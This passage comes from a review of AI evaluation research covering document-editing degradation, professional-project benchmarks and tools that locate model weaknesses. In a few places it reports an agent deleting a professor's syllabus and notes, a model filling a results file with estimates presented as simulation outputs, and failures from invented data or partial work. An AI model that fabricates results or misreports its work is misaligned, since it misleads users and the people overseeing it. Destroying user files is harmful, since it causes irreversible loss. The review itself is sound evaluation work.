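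He also noted that the models could have made targeted changes by writing Python. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for 10%. Laban and colleagues designed the edits to require some understanding of the text, so that a short program would not be enough. They also acknowledge that their harness was basic, so the results don't show that tools in general fail to help.

An experiment with other editing methods supports part of Willison's argument. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 30 small editing tasks to GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks used projects written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and each had a planted fault, such as an unwanted change to the draft. Models that rewrote whole files succeeded in about 4% of attempts, and those that submitted patches (lists of specific changes) succeeded in 26% to 32%. The rate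 rose to 84% to 89% when the system enforced a "contract", which limits the files and number of lines a model may change and lists passages it must keep.

The contracts blocked every planted fault, while the two patch methods let through 132 and 120 faults, in 180 attempts each. Automatic checks therefore seem to have mattered more than patches. Because the faults were planted, these success rates don't describe ordinary use.

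The edits in the two studies are also very different. A patch is ideal for changing an article's title, but splitting a ledger by category moves every entry, so a patch would be about as long as the ledger itself. A program that moves the entries without retyping them might work better for that kind of edit, with the model used only to specify where each one belongs.

Microsoft's follow-up article, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much the checks and tools help.

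### Deleted and corrupted content

Users are more likely to notice missing content than altered content. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements such as ledger entries before and after editing. Their formulas are

coverage = min(n_after / n_before, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

If the 200-entry ledger ends up with 194 entries and a score of 0.85, its coverage is 0.97. Of the 15 points it lost, 3 come from deletion and 12 from corruption.

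In the 38 domains where such counts make sense, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, and 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This method can misclassify errors. If a model drops six entries and invents six others, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classed as corruption. The researchers therefore also labelled individual failures by type, and deletion made up 28% to 43% of them, depending on the model. The models differed less by this measure, but corruption was still more common than deletion.

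Newer models can still delete content. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a Claude agent deleted the syllabus and a year of the professor's lecture notes. A loss like that is hard to miss, but a ledger with the right number of entries and a few wrong amounts could go to the auditors without anyone noticing the errors.

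### Which edits were hardest?

The researchers labelled each edit with the operations it requires and compared GPT-5.2's scores over almost 15,000 single round trips. The model scored lower on edits that involved splitting and merging files, sorting content into categories, or working with specialised formats, and higher on those that changed short pieces of text or handled references. Laban and colleagues suggest that restructuring is harder because the model has to keep track of the whole document, and content can easily be misplaced or lost.

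These labels predict very little about the score on any particular edit. The strongest correlation was −0.08, for splitting and merging, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Average scores differed more by number of operations, from 94.0% for edits with one operation to 82.6% for those with five, but few edits had five. An office that wants to know whether a model can safely split its ledger should test that edit on its own files.

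### What a round trip can miss

A model that ignores both instructions and returns the document unchanged gets a perfect score. To see how often models took such shortcuts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 individual edits from runs with both high and low scores. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts to follow the instruction and 3.0% as unchanged, empty or unrelated outputs. For the ten best models, the latter share was 1.7%. Even in the round trips with the lowest scores, 82.3% of the edits were classified as attempts.

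The models rarely did nothing, but in 16.7% of cases they carried out only part of the instruction. A smaller change is usually easier to undo, so the scores may make the models look somewhat better than they are. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 19 models in the study, so the check relies partly on a model's judgement of its own work.

Some mistakes don't affect the score because the backward edit undoes them. If a model puts a train ticket in the file for meals when it splits the ledger, the merge restores the ticket to its place by date, and the ledger scores 100% as long as the entry is unchanged. But a treasurer who used the split files to work out the club's travel spending would have got the wrong answer. Laban and colleagues accept that a high score shows only that the content survived, not that the edits were good. Nobody can tell from a low score whether the forward or the backward edit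 caused the damage, and errors in the merge wouldn't affect a user who only needed the ledger split.

The method also rules out work without a clear inverse, such as shortening a report or improving its style. The same problem may have affected a small experiment with images. Nine image models edited six photographs, and the best kept only about 30% after 20 interactions. One edit was to repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then restore it without seeing the original. The painted version might not contain enough detail for anyone to do that, so part of the low score may come from the task rather than the models.

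The study has no human baseline for text. One commenter on Hacker News argued that people would do even worse than the models if they had to read a document and write it all out again. That may be true, but people usually edit by changing the relevant passage and leaving the rest of the file untouched, and users can ask an agent to do the same.

Users can also review changes as they go. Several commenters described comparing versions with software that highlights every difference, which works well for small edits but less well when an edit rearranges the whole document. For the ledger, a bookkeeper could compare the number of entries and the total amount before and after each edit. That alone would catch the six missing payments and the $510 error, but not a ticket in the wrong category or two payments with swapped amounts.

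## Agents' Last Exam: whole professional projects

DELEGATE-52 tested whether a model could edit a document without damaging it. A whole professional project also requires interpreting a brief, operating specialised software and delivering finished files. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam to test agents on such projects. It has 1,490 instances in 55 subfields, including finance, radiology, animation and manufacturing. An agent gets a virtual computer with the necessary software and up to five hours, and a program usually grades the agent's files.

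### How a project gets into the test

The team started from O*NET's list of occupations and had GPT-4o mini pick out those with suitable computer-based work. Merging related entries left 117 occupation codes, which the team grouped into 51 subfields. It then added four subfields for newer kinds of work.

More than 250 experts contributed, mostly by submitting projects that had once taken them days or weeks. A project has to match real practice and be large enough. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a race is acceptable. The output must also be checkable, so the team would turn down "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accepts reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. This rule favours work with a known right answer, and would probably exclude the leadership programme from the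 MIT study.

Reviewers first accept a submission or return it for revision. Engineers turn accepted projects into runnable instances, write the scoring programs and do a trial run. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the agent will have enough information.

One task can have several instances. A milling task, for example, has 18, each with a different workpiece. Sun and colleagues report 960 tasks and 1,490 instances, but in one of their figures, 960 is the number of instances that outside experts submitted, and the team commissioned the other 530. The number of separate tasks is therefore uncertain.

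Only 150 instances are public. Another 1,017 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them, and 323 still await the final check. The team plans to move private instances into the public set from time to time and retire old ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on the full pool than on the public set, which contains all of the hardest instances.

### One project from submission to score

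One instance involves injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a mould. Engineers simulate the process to choose pressures and times. The agent receives a project file for the simulation program Moldex3D, a list of process settings and a blank results file. It must enter the settings, run the simulation and fill in values such as injection pressure, clamping force, cycle time and part weight.

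The expert's reference values are in a folder that the agent can't open. The scoring program gives zero if the results file is missing, unreadable or empty. Otherwise it accepts each number that is within 1% of the reference. If the reference pressure were 50 megapascals, the program would accept 50.4 but not 51.

Claude Opus 4.7, working in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, found the right settings in Moldex3D and submitted a results file. But some of the numbers in the file were estimates rather than simulation results, and the run scored 0.476 out of 1. Sun and colleagues report both a *mean score*, which includes such partial credit, and a *full-pass rate*, which counts only instances with full credit.

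Most tasks have a precondition like the check on the results file, which the paper calls a *gate*. In the milling task, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. But if the simulation shows the cutting tool colliding with something, the score is zero, however good the surface is.

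That is reasonable for milling, where a collision could wreck the machine, but gates can seem harsh elsewhere. In a music task, the agent had to turn a recording into a printed score, a digital file of the notes and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the digital file but apparently not the other two, so it got zero before the program compared any notes.

Ordinary code grades 93.2% of the published tasks. For the rest, mostly those with images or video, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code combines the answers.

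### Pass rates by tier, model and harness

The public set has three tiers. Near-Term contains projects that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one instance from every subfield, and Last-Exam has the hardest projects. The table gives full-pass rates (%) for some models available by May 2026. Codex is OpenAI's harness, and the Cursor and OpenClaw harnesses work with models from several companies.

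| Model | Harness | Near-Term (59) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (35) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 42.4 | 20.0 | 8.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 39.0 | 18.2 | 2.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 34.7 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 15.3 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 32.2 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 23.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
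| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 29.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | OpenClaw | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The Last-Exam figures are too coarse to rank models. The tier has 35 instances, so each is worth 2.9 points, and GPT-5.5 passed three in Codex and one in OpenClaw. The low rates also partly reflect how the tier is defined, since Sun and colleagues describe it as the one where most agents pass nothing. They therefore don't show that agents are bad at other work.

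Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. In the OpenClaw harness, the best and worst of 12 models differed by 16.8 percentage points in overall pass rate. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. (These figures are from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those in the main table.) The comparison may overstate the importance of the model, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared and the 12 models included some weak ones.

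The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, which passed 22.3% of tasks in OpenClaw, 12.8% in ALE-Claw (the team's simplified version of OpenClaw) and 7.4% in Codex. Its OpenClaw score was slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7's best score in any harness, and its Codex score was lower than Opus 4.7's worst. The Codex score is so low that that set-up may have been faulty. Even so, a buyer who saw only one of these scores could easily have picked the wrong model.

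Results also varied by field. Averaged over harnesses, the mean scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were around 60% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 30% in visual media and education.

### Which figure is current?

The paper's abstract gives a full-pass rate of 2.6% for the hardest tier, which matches the average across the 25 combinations of model and harness in the main table. The best set-ups in that table reach 8.6%. GPT-5.5 in Codex also has a rate of 2.6% on this tier on a later leaderboard, where it passed one of 38 instances, compared with three of 35 in the main table.

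Overall rates have risen since, partly because models have improved and partly because the test has changed.

| Results | Public instances | Leading set-up | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's main table | 149 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 26.2% |
| Version 1 leaderboard, now archived | about 150 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% |
| Version 1.1, earlier snapshot | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 45.9% |
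| Version 1.1, newest figures | 122 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% |

Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the test, publishes the archived results on its *Agents' Last Exam* page, along with the latest top three for version 1.1. In that top three, Claude Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and Qwen 4 (46.7%) score almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. On the archived version, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 53.7% of the Near-Term tier, 32.7% of Full-Spectrum and 15.8% of Last-Exam.

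Scores from versions 1 and 1.1 are not comparable. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.4%, five points more than on version 1 with the same harness and reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra gained more than eight points, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 30%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 30.3% to 5.7%, probably mostly because the newer leaderboard lists its reasoning effort as "off".

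Even a single document can mix figures from different dates. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that co-leads the test, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 30.6% of the tasks. The same issue also gives 25.2% for the best agent, evidently from before GPT-5.6 came out. The test may soon change again, since the team planned to expand it to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026.

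### Why the agents failed

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex read the records of failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and write a report on each. GPT-4o then sorted the reports into categories:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Missing domain knowledge | 25% |
| Stopped early or left out deliverables | 17% |
| Wrong output format | 10% |
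| Bug or calculation error | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble with a graphical program | 4% |

These figures don't support the conclusion in the paper's main text that a lack of domain knowledge is the biggest obstacle. Missing knowledge accounts for a quarter of the failures, and GPT-4o was instructed to use "wrong strategy" only for mistakes that did not come from ignorance of the field.

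The published examples also look more like carelessness than ignorance. In an animation task, the agent had to reproduce the movements in a video of about 13.6 seconds but delivered about four seconds. In a radiology task, it had to choose between two readers' markings on each of nine chest X-rays. It examined a few of the images in detail and decided the rest largely by rules of thumb.

The categories also overlap. When the agent estimated moulding values instead of waiting for the simulation, it both invented results and stopped early. Sun and colleagues don't describe any human check of the labels, and the analysis covers one model in one harness, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The distinction still matters in practice, because a harness could keep the agent running until every required file exists but can't easily supply knowledge of radiology.

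Most agents also avoided the professional software. A graphical program is the main tool in 34% of the public instances, but these agents wrote scripts and made little use of the mouse and screen. Sun and colleagues also attribute this to missing knowledge, although a script can be a sensible choice when it produces the right file.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests from 2025 also use real professional work but rely on human judges. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its public set has five tasks per occupation, each with a request, source files and a deliverable made by an expert. Other experts compare the model's deliverable with the human one without knowing which is which, and the usual measure is how often the model wins or ties. In the original results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half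 of the time. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

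GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts in 83% of comparisons on GDPval but passed at most 22% of Agents' Last Exam, partly because the two tests apply different standards. On GDPval, a model can win with a flawed spreadsheet if the expert's has worse flaws. In the moulding task from Agents' Last Exam, one number that is 2% off prevents a full pass. Nobody knows how often a second human expert would get every number within 1%.

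GDPval results also depend on whose work the model's is compared with and who does the comparing. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models on the 220 public tasks. One of them, GLM 5.2, matched or beat experts who had worked alone about twice as often as it matched or beat experts who had used AI. The grader was another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, so these results can't be compared with OpenAI's.

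Results also depend on which tasks a study admits. The MIT study kept only tasks where GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save time, and its instances required only a written answer. Agents' Last Exam requires finished files, often from specialised programs. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of visual work, an area where agents also did badly in Agents' Last Exam.

A single model can therefore score very differently on different tests. On its first attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6% of the professional tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1, a test from the company Mercor. Snorkel AI lists it at 7.9% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Changing the scoring rule can also reorder the models within one test. Mercor (2026) reports that the rankings below first place shifted after it revised APEX-Agents, most notably to stop rewarding noncommittal answers.

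### A ten-part project

Scoring and task size can greatly affect an agent's results. If a project has ten equally weighted parts, and an agent has the same chance of getting each one right and makes errors independently, its chance of a full pass is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each part right | Average partial credit | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
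| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |

When an agent goes from getting 80% of a project's parts right to 95%, it gains 15 points of partial credit, while its full-pass rate on ten-part projects rises more than fivefold. The full-pass rate also depends on task size. The 95% agent would pass 95% of one-part tasks, 60% of ten-part projects and 8% of fifty-part projects, so testers using different task sizes could accurately report very different pass rates for the same agent.

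Real errors are not independent, and the full-pass rate depends heavily on how they cluster. An agent with 80% partial credit might complete eight projects in ten perfectly and get nothing right in the other two, which gives a full-pass rate of 80%. Or it might get a fifth of every project wrong, which gives a full-pass rate of zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to the first kind. Its mean score on the archived version of Agents' Last Exam was 63.2%. If each project had ten independent parts, a model with that score would fully pass about 1% of projects, but Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 38.2%. On the rest, it earned about 40% of the credit on average ((63.2 − 38.2) / 61.8). Like the editing models in DELEGATE-52, it did some jobs perfectly and others badly.

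The two measures can also rank agents differently. On the Near-Term tier, GPT-5.5 had a higher mean score in ALE-Claw than in Codex (74.0% against 70.7%) but a lower full-pass rate (35.6% against 42.4%).

Full passes matter most to someone who wants to use the work as delivered. Partial credit is more relevant when a person will finish the job, but it doesn't measure how long that will take. If an agent gets nine parts of a report right and leaves the tenth blank, a person may be able to finish it in an hour. In the moulding task, though, an engineer would have had to rerun the simulation, which was most of the job, to tell which numbers were estimates.

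### Would the same agent pass again?

A full-pass rate doesn't show whether an agent would pass the same project a second time. Sun and colleagues ran some of their set-ups three times, and the standard deviation of the mean score was usually between one and three points. The averages were therefore fairly stable, but individual projects could still have gone from pass to fail if others went from fail to pass.

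Two very different agents could both have an average pass rate of 60%. A steady agent would always pass the same three-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest. An erratic one would have a 60% chance on every task, every time. Three attempts at each task would tell them apart:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 60% | 94% |
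| Tasks passed all three times | 60% | 22% |

If the work is easy to check, an office could rerun the erratic agent after a failure, but rerunning the steady agent wouldn't help.

Repeating the runs in a second harness would also help to separate the model's faults from those of the software around it. If a model fails a task every time in one harness and passes it every time in another, the harness is probably the cause. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% on MBABench 2.0 in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, or 16 and 8 of the 101 tasks. Repeated runs could show whether that gap persists.

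## Programs that search for a model's weak spots

CheckList's users worked through a grid of abilities that people had written by hand. A program can do some of this searching. It can look through the thousands of graded answers from a benchmark run for patterns that the average score doesn't show. It can also write new probes, choosing each one based on earlier failures.

### Grouping questions by ability

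Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, sort a benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities and look for branches where a model does badly. They build the tree in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question and its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required, without mentioning the details of the question.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings.
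3. A clustering program divides the questions into between two and ten groups with similar embeddings. It then divides each group in the same way until no clear division remains.
4. GPT-4o mini names each branch by summarising the names of the branches below it.

The user then sets an accuracy threshold, and the program tests whether the model's accuracy on each branch is significantly below it. With a threshold of 70%, a branch of 20 questions counts as weak if the model gets ten or fewer right. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score that low only 4.8% of the time. The program reports a weak branch only if all of its larger sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it looks for weak branches further down, so that it doesn't report "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements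 but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

Because the search covers many tasks, some branches will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this and leave users to account for it when choosing the threshold.

The researchers compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff prompts a model to list the weaknesses it finds in 50 failures and 50 successes, while QualEval sorts all the questions into a single layer of about 20 abilities. The researchers invented test results for an imaginary model so that they would know its weaknesses in advance. It had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, and each of ten planted weaknesses that a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the version. EvalTree's lists usually matched the planted weaknesses better than the best list from either earlier method.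 For example, EvalTree identified trouble using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, while the other methods reported only trouble with polynomials or equations.

The planted weaknesses were all abilities that a short phrase could describe, the kind EvalTree looks for. In a more practical test, Zeng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on new maths problems aimed at its weak branches, and its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as with general maths problems.

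A model can also score poorly on a branch because the grading is bad. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Sorting wrong answers by cause

One maths question asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the different orderings of 10, 10 and 1. One model found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. An ability tree would count this as a failure at number theory, although the model's number theory was correct.

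ErrorMap, the method Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used for their diagnoses, examines a model's wrong answers as well as the questions. An analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. For the cubes problem, the label was "Incomplete solution set". The analyst then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns each label to one of them. It can repeat this within a category to find narrower types of error.

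ErrorAtlas is the resulting set of 17 categories. The table shows the most common ones, with separate figures for three benchmarks of difficult maths, science and exam questions.

| Type of error | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something required | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misunderstood what the task required | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1% | 35% |
| Identified something wrongly | 9.0% | 12% |
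| Calculation | 8.5% | 22% |
| Wrong output format | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | under 1% |

ErrorAtlas has no separate figures for language tasks. The closest substitute is the first column, which includes tasks such as writing clinical notes, answering patients' questions and describing tables, but also includes programming and tool use. Its figures suggest that models doing language tasks most often leave things out or misunderstand the request.

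The exact order of the failure categories is uncertain. The paper's main list, which is supposed to run from most to least common, puts logical reasoning first. The three exam-style benchmarks alone account for 947 logical errors, or 13% of the roughly 7,000 failures, which is more than the 9.1% given for all datasets. The percentages may weight every dataset equally, regardless of size. Leaving out something required is among the top two categories in both orders.

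ErrorMap also needs answers that show how the model went wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore left out tasks where the answer is only a label, which rules out many of those in the 2023 ChatGPT surveys.

A manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar breakdown.

### Eight tasks and four models

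Another way to group tasks is by which models fail them. Suppose an office tries four models on eight tasks.

| Task | Topic | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a date that changes later in the meeting | Minutes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 2. Record a vote that the chair later cancels | Minutes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 3. Count the people present | Minutes | pass | pass | fail | pass |
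| 4. Count the motions | Minutes | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 5. Leave out a purchase with a later refund | Expenses | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 6. Use a corrected invoice, not the original | Expenses | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 7. Count the taxi receipts | Expenses | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 8. Count the unpaid invoices | Expenses | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The next table counts the passes, first by topic and then by pattern of failure.

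| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes (1–4) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Expenses (5–8) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Tasks 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every model looks mediocre at everything when the results are grouped by topic. Grouping them by the pattern of failure is more useful: A and B seem to miss later corrections, and C can't count, so the office could safely give C the corrected invoices and A the counting.

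The pass/fail table doesn't contain the explanation, though. Someone has to look at tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6 and notice that each involves a later correction. The same pattern would also appear if the software running A and B cut off the end of long documents.

### Grouping by failure pattern on a larger scale

Saban's FailureScope applies this idea to 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed, and gave each a row of passes and fails for 18 models. Twelve older models had results on only three of the benchmarks, which left more than half of the entries missing. Saban filled each gap with that model's average. A clustering program then grouped the tasks by their rows, giving a small weight to their wording, and GPT-5.4 named each of the 25 groups from five examples.

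To test the groups, Saban set one model aside, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and tried to rank them from weakest to strongest for the missing model using only a few tasks. He measured success by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of groups in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The 0.81 from 50 tasks spread over the groups means that about 90% of pairs were in the right order, and the 0.34 from 50 random tasks means about 67% were.

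| How Saban chose the tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over FailureScope's groups | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Spread over the six benchmarks | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The large advantage appears only at 50 tasks. Taking some tasks from each benchmark reaches 0.64 with 50 tasks and does slightly better from 100 tasks on. These figures are for ranking one model's weaknesses. When Saban used 25 tasks to rank the models themselves, random choice worked better than FailureScope's groups (a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.60).

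FailureScope can also predict a model's weak groups without testing the model, by assuming it has the same weak groups as the most similar model. These predictions had an AUC of 0.88, meaning they ranked a weak group above one that wasn't weak 88% of the time. Predictions based on what most models did had an AUC of 0.74.

However, the underlying results look faulty. All four recent models, including GPT-5.4, failed the same 356 of the 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, so GPT-5.4 scored at most 29%. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 88.7% of MMLU questions correctly. In FailureScope's business governance group, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, failed 7%. All four recent models also failed 453 of 500 short Python problems from one benchmark but did well on a similar one.

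A mistake in the prompts or the grading would explain all this. It could also explain why general knowledge and Python problems ended up in the same groups, which Saban attributes to a shared pattern of failure. The 0.81 may partly measure how easily a small sample reveals such a mistake.

Grouping tasks by failure pattern can at least help a tester spot such problems. In a separate set of 363 conversation tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always failed the 21 tasks in one group, while four other models never failed them. Saban suspects that the harness caused GPT-5.4's failures.

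### Letting results choose between descriptions

EvalTree groups questions by description, while FailureScope groups them mostly by results. TIDE, by Chen and colleagues, combines the two approaches. GPT-5.2 reads the questions and reference answers, but no model's answers, and proposes ten rules for dividing the questions, such as by topic, number of steps or answer format. It then sorts the questions by each rule. A program scores each division using the models' results, keeps the best one, and repeats the process within each group.

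The score for a division is

gain = ½ [V(all) − Σ wₖV(k)] + ½ [Σ wₖS(k) − S(all)]

where wₖ is the share of questions in group k. V is the variance of a model's scores, averaged over the models, and S is the variance between the models' average scores. A division therefore scores well if each model does about equally well throughout a group and the models differ from one another within it. The program also marks down divisions that leave one group very small.

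In the office example, dividing the tasks by topic gives a gain of 0.003, and dividing them by whether they involve a later correction gives 0.175. TIDE would choose the second rule if GPT-5.2 had proposed it.

Chen and colleagues compared TIDE with four earlier methods, including SkillVerse, which builds a tree from a model's written critiques of answers. They tested five models on four benchmarks, using one set of 1,500 questions from each benchmark to find weaknesses and a second set of 1,500 to check them. The table shows how far accuracy on the reported weak groups fell below the model's overall accuracy on the second set, averaged over the five models. Consistency is the correlation between the order of the weak groups on the first set and their order on the second, averaged over all benchmarks.

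| Method | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning) | DROP (reading) | BBQ (social bias) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | 5.2 points | 24.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 0.89 |
| EvalTree | 6.5 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| TextDiff | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| QualEval | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| SkillVerse | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.23 |

TIDE found the largest drop in 18 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations. EvalTree's better average on MMLU-Pro comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2, where it found a drop of 12.1 points and TIDE found a drop of 1.4. Some of TIDE's advantage in consistency may come from its settings. It requires at least 100 questions in a group, whereas EvalTree will report a branch with as few as five, which is too few for a stable result.

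Using the results clearly helped. When the program picked at random among GPT-5.2's proposed rules, the drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5.

On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were a point apart overall, but on reasoning about anatomy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.0% and GPT-5.4 61.9%. This was the largest gap among many groups of questions, so some of it is probably luck.

### Writing new probes during the search

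None of these programs can find a weakness that the benchmark doesn't test. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from benchmark questions but has a language model write new ones. In the broad mode, the language model sees a representative question from each topic so far and has to write one about something different. In the narrow mode, it changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name, to see whether the failure recurs. The language model can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer, and it writes only questions whose answers can be checked.

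The program keeps all the questions in a tree, with each new question below the one it came from. To decide where to add the next one, it moves down the tree, at each level choosing the branch with the highest value of

E/N + β√(log N₀ / N)

N is the number of probes so far in that branch, E is the number the model failed, and N₀ is the number of probes in the parent branch. The first term favours branches with many failures, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

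Suppose β is 1 and the parent branch has had 12 probes. The model failed six of the ten probes about dates and neither of the two about currencies. Dates score 0.6 + √(2.48/10) = 1.10, and currencies score 0 + √(2.48/2) = 1.11, so the program tries currencies again. If the model passes that probe too, the score for currencies drops to 0.92 and the program returns to dates.

After the search, GPT-5.2 describes each error, and a clustering program groups failures with similar questions and errors. A model then writes a description of each group based on a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help it describe where the failures stop.

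Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from questions in five benchmarks. They report that it found a wider and more detailed range of failure modes than the benchmarks or earlier automatic methods did.

### Do the descriptions fit the failures?

All of these methods use a language model to describe their findings, and a description can be convincing but wrong. GPT-4o mini wrote EvalTree's labels and, when Zeng and colleagues tested the method, also determined which questions matched them. If it misinterpreted a type of question, it could easily make the same error in both labeling and matching.

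Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked ErrorAtlas with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B. Given a failure, its assigned category and another chosen at random, the model picked the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but a random alternative is often obviously wrong, so the check is a poor test for confusion between similar categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning".

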